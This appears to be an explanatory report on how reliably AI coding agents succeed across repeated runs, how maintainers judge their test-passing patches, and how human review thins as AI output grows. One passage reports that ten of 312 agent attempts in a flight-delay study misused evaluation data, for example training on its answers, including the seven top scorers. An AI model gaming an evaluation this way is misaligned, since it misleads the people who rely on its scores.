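Even with a clear description and fair tests, a coding agent can write a correct program in one run and a faulty one in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) point out in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers report a score from a single run per task. Such a score doesn't show whether the agent is unable to do the tasks it failed or was just unlucky.

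### Pass@k and pass^k

If each of k attempts at a task succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k) and the chance that all succeed (pass^k) are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{k} = q^k$$

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks. Pass^k applies to runs the same multiplication that pⁿ applies to requirements.

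Suppose model A solves each task in 70 percent of runs, while model B always solves the same 70 percent of tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Average score of a single run | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Model A fails three times in a row with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent, so it nearly always succeeds at least once. It succeeds three times in a row with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 percent.

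The two models have the same average score, but a user should treat them differently. If model A writes a faulty program, running it again will probably help, as long as the user can tell a correct program from a faulty one. Running model B again after a failure wastes money, but its user can learn which tasks to give it. For work that nobody checks, such as a nightly job that updates a website, pass^k is more relevant. Model A would complete the job five nights in a row only 17 percent of the time.

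Researchers have to estimate these rates from a limited number of runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, estimate pass^k as the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. If 7 of 10 runs succeed, 35 of the 120 groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 29 percent. At least one run succeeds in 119 of the groups, so the estimate of pass@3 is 99 percent.

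For a given average score, the two measures differ most when every task is equally hard, as for model A. They are equal when the agent solves each task either every time or never, as for model B.

### How often coding agents repeat a success

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of 284 tasks from 18 open-source projects. The tasks cover answering questions about a codebase, writing tests for existing code, and reorganising code without changing what it does. A language model grades each attempt against a checklist, which averages 10 to 17 items depending on the type of task. An attempt passes only if it satisfies every mandatory item and any automatic checks.

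Pass@3 was generally two to three times as high as pass^3. The table shows the results for models running in their developers' own harnesses.

| Model and harness | Average score of a single run | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex | 37.4% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 34.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% |
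| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 25.2% | 13.9% |

If all tasks had been equally hard for GPT-5.4, its pass^3 would have been about 8 percent. Its actual pass^3 was 29.2 percent, so about two thirds of its successful attempts were on tasks that it passed all three times. The other successes were on tasks that it passed once or twice, so its pass@3 must lie between 51 percent (if it passed all of those tasks twice) and 72 percent (if it passed all of them once).

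Two agents with similar averages can differ much more in pass^3. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 3 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its pass^3 was 8.5 points higher. Changing the harness can instead affect the average more than pass^3. GPT-5.4 averaged 38.0 percent in a minimal harness, 5.5 points less than in Codex, but its pass^3 was almost the same at 28.9 percent.

The grader probably explains only a little of this variation. Raghavendra and colleagues ran it five times on the same 30 answers, and it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2 percent of 510 checklist items. The other four or so items could have changed the result for at most four of the 30 answers.

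Newer models still vary between runs, though most of their failures are on tasks they never pass. Gou and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-6 Astra, in the black-box setting, fully rebuilt five of the 18 circuits in both attempts, two in one attempt and 11 in neither. For Claude Opus 5.5, the numbers were six, two and ten. In *Change2Task*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times on 1,000 tasks from private industrial codebases. It solved 11.0 percent per run on average, and 14.6 percent at least once. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved about 30 percent at least once.

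Other agents are less consistent. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on problems in operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocating resources. The model solved 47 of 107 tasks in at least one of three runs, but only 14 in all three. Of the 34 hard tasks, it solved 11 at least once and one in all three runs.

An agent's total score can stay stable across runs even when its results on individual test cases change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent five times with the model GLM-5.1, and the agent's quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. Only 15 of the 32 test cases passed in every run, and one failed in every run. The other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others, and these changes largely cancelled out in the total.

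Random variation also makes it harder to compare models. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be due to chance.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had six pairings of agent and model each make 52 attempts to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Results typically varied more between attempts by the same pairing than between the six pairings' averages. In comparisons based on three attempts each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

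Keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program, but only after the researchers had rejected attempts that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 attempts had misused the evaluation data, for example by training on its answers, including the seven that scored highest. A high pass@k is therefore useful only to someone who can tell which successes are valid.

### The same mistake every time

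An agent can also fail in the same way on every run. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Mehta measured how much the runs differed in their number of steps, their commands and their final patches. Across the 200 combinations of model and task, these kinds of variation were almost unrelated, with correlations of at most 0.14. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the steadiest step counts of the four models, for example, but its patches were the least alike. (Mehta's text calls its patches the most consistent, but the paper's own figures show the opposite.)

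On most tasks, either all five patches passed the hidden tests or none did.

| Model | Average score of a single run | Tasks with five patches submitted and none correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Mehta calls this pattern "silent semantic failure". The agent finishes normally and returns a plausible patch every time, so an operator who checks only for crashes or missing patches will not notice the failure. Gemini's failures were easier to spot because it often ran out of steps without submitting a patch.

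One task concerned Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. When a user added a certain kind of array to a table, the library silently converted it to another type. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, a change of four lines. In all five runs, Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning about it. GPT-5 made the same mistake. Comparing attempts can reveal errors that vary from run to run, but it would not have revealed this one.

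Mehta concludes that agents repeatedly produce the same wrong fix, because failed patches for one task resemble each other far more than patches for different tasks do. This is weak evidence, since any two patches for the same task are likely to edit the same files. GPT-5's patches had an average text similarity of 0.27 on the tasks it always failed and 0.29 over all tasks. If both figures use the same measure, its patches for the tasks it always failed were no more alike than its patches in general. The Astropy case is better evidence of a shared misreading.

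Flawed tasks may also cause some of the repeated failures. On eight of the 50 tasks, every model failed every run. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found serious flaws in many of the problems that its own model kept failing. An agent that meets the written requirements will fail such a task every time.

Simple changes to the instructions didn't solve the problem. When GPT-5 had to state its understanding of the bug before editing, its score went from 44.4 to 46.0 percent, and Claude's went from 65.2 to 64.8. When GPT-5 had to write a failing test first, it scored 44.0 percent; a test based on a misreading of the bug will also accept a patch based on the same misreading.

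A model can also miss the same requirement in every run even when it is stated outright. In one SWE Atlas task, a new function had to return a stored result when a program called it again with the same input. Claude Sonnet 4.6's version repeated the work instead and failed the same hidden test in all three attempts. *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark for improvements such as faster code, reports that one agent using GPT-4.1 achieved an average improvement of exactly zero in all five runs.

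A model's consistency may still be a sign of its overall quality. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that behaved more consistently on repeated tasks also tended to be more accurate. In Mehta's data, Claude had the steadiest step counts and the highest score, and Llama 4 was last on both. But we can't tell from a pattern across models whether five matching patches for a particular bug are correct.

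### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat consistency as one of four parts of reliability, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency means that an agent behaves alike when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness means that it still works if a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rephrases the request.
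- Predictability means that its stated confidence indicates when it is likely to be right.
- Safety means that it rarely breaks rules and does little harm when it does.

They measure these with twelve metrics. For consistency of outcomes, let p_t be the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on task t, and let T be the number of tasks. The metric is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

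A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With enough runs, model A would score 0.16 and model B would score 1. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, because the metric excludes accuracy by design.

The first version of the study appeared in February 2026. A later version, for the ICML conference, covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and corrects an error in the earlier consistency calculation. The study uses two benchmarks, neither of which consists mainly of coding tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found to be free of errors.

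Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the tools' data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. They combined consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score, but kept safety separate because an average could hide rare, serious harm.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many were still sensitive to rewording.

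Predictability results were mixed. Calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination, or whether an agent is more confident when right than when wrong, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. An agent that solves 70 percent of its tasks and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a user decide which programs to check.

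The slow rise in overall reliability partly reflects how Rabanser and colleagues measured it. Most models already scored near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, which left little room to improve. The consistency metric can also fall as an agent gets better. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0, while its pass^k rises. The study supports the claim that accuracy gains don't automatically make agents consistent, but it is weaker evidence that agents have become no more dependable.

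### Why identical runs differ

The most obvious source of variation is sampling, the partly random choice of each token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token.

Runs can still differ at temperature 0 because computers round numbers. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

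These differences can affect whether a task passes. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared first attempts at web development tasks from two identical set-ups at temperature 0. With one model, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 percent) passed in one run and failed in the other. With a second model, 12.7 percent did. Rounding may not account for all of this. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note that a company that hosts a model can change the software behind it at any time without telling the user.

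The harness also affects how reliably an agent succeeds across repeated runs. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) reorganised an agent's tools while keeping what they could do nearly the same. For Qwen3Coder-30B, pass^5, pass^7 and pass^9 each rose by about 6 or 7 points.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to separate several sources of variation in the results of agents that operate a desktop computer. One agent, using GPT-5, solved about 78 percent of tasks in at least one of ten runs but only about 36 percent in all ten.

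The first experiment removed the agent's own randomness by running three open models at temperature 0, on software that avoids the rounding differences caused by other requests. Pass^3 rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for Qwen. For all three, the average score of a single run was still higher than pass^3, so some tasks passed in one run and failed in another. If the software worked as intended, the cause must have been the environment, for instance a window that took longer to open.

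Further experiments with stronger models tested cosmetic changes to the desktop, clearer instructions, and a plan based on the agent's earlier runs. The table shows pass^3 for each condition.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
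| Clarified instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan revised after more runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Clarification helped all three models, GPT-5 the most. However, the researchers wrote the clarified instructions using the grading script, so the instructions also contained more information about what the grader would check. GPT-5's average score rose from 57.6 to 68.1 percent, so part of the gain in pass^3 came from greater accuracy and not just steadier behaviour. The plans helped GPT-5 and Kimi but made Claude less reliable at first. The researchers wrote the plans using the true results of the earlier runs, which a user would often not have.

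The environment probably matters less for coding agents. A desktop agent reads screenshots and clicks on windows that may move or load slowly. Coding benchmarks usually start each run from an identical copy of the files, and most commands return the same output every time, except for flaky tests and network services. Changing plans may also do less harm, since a coding agent can run the visible tests and drop an approach that fails. Unclear instructions are the most likely of these causes to affect coding agents too, because vague wording also lowered scores on short programming problems.

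## Human review, surveys and company data: what near-correctness does to trust

Most coding benchmarks use automatic tests to score code, but software projects don't rely on tests alone. In an open-source project, a maintainer decides whether to accept a patch, usually after reading it and sometimes after asking for corrections. A patch that passes every test can still fail this review. It may have a fault that no test covers or ignore the project's unwritten conventions.

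### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often this happens. It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, for a separate check.

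The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. METR didn't tell them which patches were human-written, though they may have recognised some or guessed from the style. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to review as they normally would but to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

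The maintainers accepted about 68 percent of the human patches, although their own projects had once accepted all of them. METR treated this as a measure of how much review decisions vary, and divided every model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. If maintainers accepted a model's patches on 34 percent of the problems, its adjusted score would be 50 percent.

On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the automatic ones, and the unadjusted scores were 34.9 points below. These two differences imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 percent of problems and satisfied a maintainer on about 23 percent, or 33 percent after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for variation in their decisions. Calculated from the averages, the adjusted rejection rate is slightly lower,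 at just over 40 percent, and the unadjusted rate is about 60 percent.

The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 54 to 80 percent. That range would put the adjusted difference between roughly 15 and 29 points, still well above zero. METR acknowledges that its margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

Some rejections concerned function and others style. In the most serious cases, the patch didn't resolve the reported problem or had bugs of its own. Other patches resolved the problem but broke something else in the project. The mildest complaints were about code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's standards. Only the rejections for function show that a program missed part of what the report required, since a patch with poor style may still meet every written requirement.

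Maintainers' mix of reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found basic functional faults in more of its test-passing patches. Maintainers accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4. Its main improvement was that they rejected its patches for quality alone on many problems where the earlier model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

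To check whether the maintainers were rejecting patches over small details, METR also had them rate how close each patch was to being acceptable, from 0 to 100 percent. About 85 percent of the human patches scored 80 percent or higher. METR's averages imply that only about 59 percent of the test-passing AI patches did, so many of the rejected patches needed more than small fixes.

METR stresses that the study compares people and models on unequal terms. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human patches had already been reviewed and corrected. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the agents lacked the ability to satisfy a maintainer. The reviews were also somewhat artificial. The problems were old, and the maintainers couldn't use the automatic checks that normally run on every change, though METR told them the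 patches had passed tests.

The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better. The study provides little evidence about the trend. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, this difference in yearly growth shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. The average gap between the two measures also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, its larger gap may reflect that reviewer's strictness as much as the project's standards.

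METR had maintainers review the 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, to see how often the tests wrongly reject a patch. They found a wrongly rejected patch on one problem (3.7 percent). METR didn't choose these patches at random, and with only 27 problems the true share could be as high as 19 percent, so the result is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which found serious flaws in about 16 percent of the benchmark's problems.

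### Code that works and code that is well made

*Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) scores the function and quality of code separately. Snorkel AI, which supplies data for AI development, built the benchmark with researchers at Princeton University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison and released it by July 2026. Its 100 tasks come from changes that experienced programmers made to 12 open-source projects. The instructions are short and informal, like a message from a colleague who has noticed a bug.

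Short instructions leave many choices to the agent, so fixed tests can reject code that works. One task was to let Harbor, the benchmark platform, run tasks with several steps. The original programmer stored the steps in a folder called "steps", but "phases" would have worked just as well. For new features like this, a second agent reads the submitted code and writes tests to fit it, following a human expert's recipe. Tests written from the recipe must pass the original programmer's solution three times out of three and never pass an empty one.

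The basic solve rate is the share of attempts that pass all the tests, fixed and adapted. The "tasteful" solve rate counts only attempts that also pass four quality checks: a list of criteria for the task, a limit on unnecessary code, a check that the code follows the project's conventions, and a comparison with the expert's solution. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge taste, and the benchmark averages their scores. The threshold is low; Henry Ehrenberg, who leads the benchmark, compares it to requiring anything better than a D in school.

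The latest leaderboard from Snorkel AI shows how much of the working code clears it.

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Share of working solutions that are also tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |

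Even for the best model, more than a third of the solutions that worked fell below the quality threshold. These models are much newer than those in METR's study, so evidently newer models still write a good deal of code that passes tests but falls short on quality. However, language models judged the quality, and although Snorkel AI calibrated them against human reviewers, no maintainer decided whether to accept these patches.

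The tasteful rate also depends on how the benchmark measures it. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 a tasteful rate of 15.9 percent on 7 July. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gave the same model 29.5 percent on 30 July, although its basic rate had fallen slightly. Between those dates, the benchmark had replaced its single judge with two, raised the number of attempts per task to three and changed which tasks counted. The two judges were on average a little stricter than the one they replaced, so the rise must come from the other changes. A difference of a few points between two models on this measure therefore means little.

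Models with the same rate can also succeed on different tasks. In late July, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 33 tasteful solutions, but only 13 tasks had tasteful solutions from all three. A programmer who has learned which tasks to trust one model with can't assume that another model is safe to use for them.

### A company that doubled its output

Benchmarks don't measure what happens after a company adopts AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. The researchers had company records of 196,212 pull requests and of which AI tools each developer used and when.

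The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90 percent of all pull requests as AI-written. AI caused only part of that rise. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and with that of coworkers in the same months, they estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

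Reviewers had to deal with 3.1 times as many pull requests, while their number grew only by half. The company filled the gap largely with automated review, which went from 19 to 84 percent of pull requests. Human review became rarer and thinner:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

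The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent. Since the total number of changes also tripled, the number without human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

The usual signs of trouble didn't appear. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91 to 85 percent. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

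These results count against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. The merge rate can't reveal faults if reviewers have become more lenient. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices the fault and decides that undoing the whole change is the best remedy. If a company shipped the faulty bill-splitting function, a diner might overpay by six cents for months before anyone traced the cause. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests in general (2.6-fold compared with 1.8-fold), but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

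The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it paid for AI tools without limits and many of its projects were new. In projects that began before 2022, output rose only slightly after adoption, and the increase could have been due to chance.

### What developers say

Surveys show how programmers feel about nearly correct code, but not how often they get it. In its 2025 survey, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow asked programmers about their frustrations with AI tools. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 66 percent chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45.2 percent said that debugging AI-generated code takes more time. Stack Overflow's own article, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), reverses the figures, giving 45 percent for almost-right answers, which it calls the number-one frustration, and 66 percent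 for extra time spent fixing them. ADTmag's version is more likely to be right, because an answer chosen by 45 percent can't rank first if another was chosen by 66 percent.

In the same survey, 46 percent distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 percent trusted it. Even so, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who use AI agents at work every day rose from 14 percent in the 2025 survey to 37 percent in April 2026.

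The 2026 Stack Overflow survey, published in October, drew about 30,900 responses. Nearly half of respondents said they trust AI when they can verify its work, but only 6.6 percent trust it with important decisions, as the Japanese technology site @IT reports in *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感*. The article gives no new figure for almost-right answers, so it doesn't show whether complaints about them have become less common as models have improved. Our World in Data points out that the respondents aren't a random sample, because frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

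Companies that sell programming tools also run surveys, and they have an interest in the answers. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 developers. Of these, 96 percent said they don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 percent said they always check it before adding it to a project, according to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026). New Relic, which sells software for monitoring running programs, found that managers rate AI-written code above their own staff's code in review but report more failures once it is in use. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* summarises that survey without giving the number of respondents. Both surveys collected opinions and did not measure how many faults the code contains.

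If programmers answered Sonar's survey honestly, many of them skip a check they believe they need. Checking everything takes time, and most of that time seems wasted when the code is usually right.

### Rare faults and relaxed reviewers

Fewer faults in the code don't guarantee that fewer get past review. If 40 of every 100 changes are faulty and alert reviewers miss 10 percent of the faulty ones, 4 escape. If a better model produces only 3 faulty changes in 100, but the reviewers have relaxed and miss 90 percent of them, 2.7 escape on average. Faulty changes fall by more than 90 percent in this example, but escapes fall by only about a third. These numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the two rates combine, and the example also assumes that reviewers never reject a sound change.

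| | 40 faulty, 10% missed | 3 faulty, 90% missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes that reviewers catch | 36 | 0.3 |
| Faulty changes that escape | 4 | 2.7 |
| Chance that a change is sound before review | 60% | 97% |
| Chance that a change is sound after approval | 93.8% | 97.3% |

The model makes over 90 percent fewer faulty changes, but only a third fewer escape. If the company also doubles its output, as the company in He and colleagues' study did, 5.4 faulty changes escape from every 200, more than the original four.

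An approved change is still safer in the second case, but almost none of that safety comes from review, which raises the chance that a change is sound by only 0.3 points. The second group of reviewers finds just one fault in every 333 changes it reads, so its members have little reason to read the next change closely, even though three in every hundred are still faulty.

Psychologists have found both kinds of lapse in other kinds of work. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation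 while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers had to step in when the system failed to react to a fault. They noticed only about a third of its failures if its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four in five if it varied.

These experiments support the direction of the effect in the calculation, but not its size. With a 30 percent miss rate, reviewers would miss only 0.9 of the 3 faulty changes, and the better model would have made the company much safer. With the two-thirds miss rate from the flight simulation, they would miss 2, half the original number. Code review also differs from both tasks because reviewers can run the program and take as long as they like, but faults in code have no fixed appearance to look for.

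Evidence from code review is indirect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no trace of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had per thousand lines in early 2024, before AI tools left any traces.

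Over the same period, comments on code without traces of AI fell almost as far, to 46 percent of the earlier level. Complacency about AI can't easily explain that decline. Overwork or a general shift to larger changes would affect both kinds of code, and some AI use probably leaves no trace.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found signs of lighter scrutiny in open-source projects. Most changes that people wrote with AI help closed without an explicit review. Contributors with no established responsibility for the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes that people wrote without AI.

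Other data suggest the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects merge agents' pull requests faster than human ones, but that pull requests from four of the five agents studied receive more comments. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes received 9 percent more human comments than comparable changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge. Reviewers at that company apparently still read some AI-written changes with extra care, even though they could no longer review all of them.

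None of these studies established which changes were faulty, so none measured how many faults reviewers missed. METR's maintainers rejected most of the AI patches, but they saw poor patches all the time, as in the first column of the table. Their alertness doesn't show how they would review if only 3 patches in 100 were faulty. A direct test would plant known faults in real changes, at different frequencies, and count how many the reviewers find. A company could do the same to estimate its own miss rate.

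If people read less of the code, oversight depends on tests, as SpecBench warns, and on reviews by other models. Fatigue doesn't affect tests as it does human reviewers, but weak tests let faulty programs through.

### When imperfect code is worth using

People also write faulty code, and software companies have long worked on that assumption. For example, the experienced programmer who wrote Harbor's multi-step feature hadn't considered that every step needs a check that its set-up has worked. Without one, a failed set-up could go unnoticed through a long and expensive run. This first version was nearly correct in just the way that models' programs are. Harbor's maintainer noticed the omission during an ordinary review, and it was fixed.

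Direct comparisons between people and models are scarce and often come from interested parties. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, looked at pull requests from 470 open-source projects. In *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, a Stack Overflow article it sponsored, it reports that AI-assisted pull requests had 1.7 times as many bugs as human ones. If the figure is right, the human changes still had about 60 percent as many bugs as the AI-assisted ones. They also had more spelling mistakes and more code that was difficult to test than the AI-assisted changes did.

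A company can therefore use a faulty source of code if the total cost is low enough. Suppose that a person needs w minutes to write a change. Reviewing a model's version takes r minutes. Reviewers send back a share c of the changes, each of which takes s minutes to repair, and a share e has a fault that escapes and later costs d minutes on average. Using the model saves time if

$$r + c\,s + e\,d < w$$

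Suppose w = 60, r = 10 and s = 40 (again assumed values). If 40 in 100 changes are faulty and reviewers are alert, c is 0.36 and e is 0.04. Review and repair then take about 24 minutes per change, so the model saves time as long as an escaped fault causes less than about 15 hours of lost time on average. With 3 faulty changes in 100 and relaxed reviewers, the limit is about 31 hours. Both limits are somewhat too strict because they leave out faults in the person's own code.

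A fault in an internal report almost always costs less than that. A single fault in software that moves money or controls access to medical records can cost far more, and the average cost depends on rare disasters that a company may not have experienced yet.

Companies can also lower d, the harm done by an escaped fault. In a staged release, they first give a new version to a small share of users, watch for errors, and roll back to the previous version if something goes wrong. If harm is proportional to the number of users affected and the time, a fault that reaches 1 percent of users for an hour does 1/2,400 of the harm of one that reaches everybody for a day.

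A staged release works best for faults that are easy to notice and reverse. If a new version crashes, the company will know within minutes. A fault that charges some diners a few cents too much raises no alarm, so the release would probably go ahead. The script that deletes the originals after a failed backup wouldn't raise an alarm either, and restoring its old version wouldn't bring the files back.

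Developers' own reports are consistent with a net benefit for many of them. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, 76 percent of regular AI users in a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, said they write code faster. In the same survey, 58 percent of developers said they spend more time reviewing AI output, and 42 percent said they spend more time correcting it. Such reports may be too optimistic. In a trial from early 2025 cited by He and colleagues, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 19 percent. But that trial used much older models on mature projects, where He and colleagues also found the smallest gains.

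## Whether models can find and repair their own errors

People could spend less time reviewing and correcting AI-written code if models did more of this themselves. To repair its own program, a model has to detect that the program is wrong, find an input that exposes the fault, and fix the code. A model can instead write several programs and try to choose the best one, which is a separate ability.

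To repair the faulty bill-splitting function, the model would have to suspect that the shares can be unequal, test the function on a bill such as 1,000 cents split among 7 people, and correct how it hands out the leftover cents.

The first three abilities form a chain:

$$P(\text{repaired}) = P(\text{judged wrong}) \times P(\text{exposed, if judged wrong}) \times P(\text{fixed, if exposed})$$

If a model recognises 70 percent of its faulty programs, exposes the fault in 80 percent of those and fixes 80 percent of the exposed faults, it repairs 45 percent of its faulty programs. Perfect testing and fixing would raise that only to 70 percent, because the model doesn't try to repair programs it judges correct. A model can sometimes fix a fault without an input that exposes it, but something must still prompt it to try. Choosing among k programs has a different limit, pass@k, which is the probability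 that at least one of them is correct.

### Faults in nearly correct programs

*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Salesforce, measures the first three abilities. It contains 173 faulty programs that language models wrote for 76 competition problems. Each program passed between 10 and 90 percent of its problem's official tests, with a median of 71 percent. Most of the faults were missed edge cases, wrong conditions or off-by-one errors.

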